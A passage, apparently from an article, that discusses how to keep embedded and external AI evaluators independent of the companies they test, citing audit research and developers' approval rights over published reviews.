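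In September, Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive pledged to match it, ANI reported that month. Such evaluators could notice problems that never appear in a finished model. But they would also see the same colleagues every day and need the company's goodwill to do their work. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In their own experiment, however, the same auditors became more truthful when their incentives changed.

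An embedded evaluator would be more independent if someone other than the host company chose it, paid it and decided when to replace it. It would also need the right to set its own questions and publish the answers, with redactions only for security or trade secrets. For example, OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol and set limits on the Hugging Face review, and readers can't check whether either affected the findings.

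Evaluators can set their own independence standards, for example by disclosing their funders, refusing fees from the companies they test and insisting on the right to publish. An evaluator that does this alone may lose work to a less strict competitor. But if retailers, insurers and regulators accept reports only from evaluators that meet the standard, a developer gains nothing by switching to one that doesn't.
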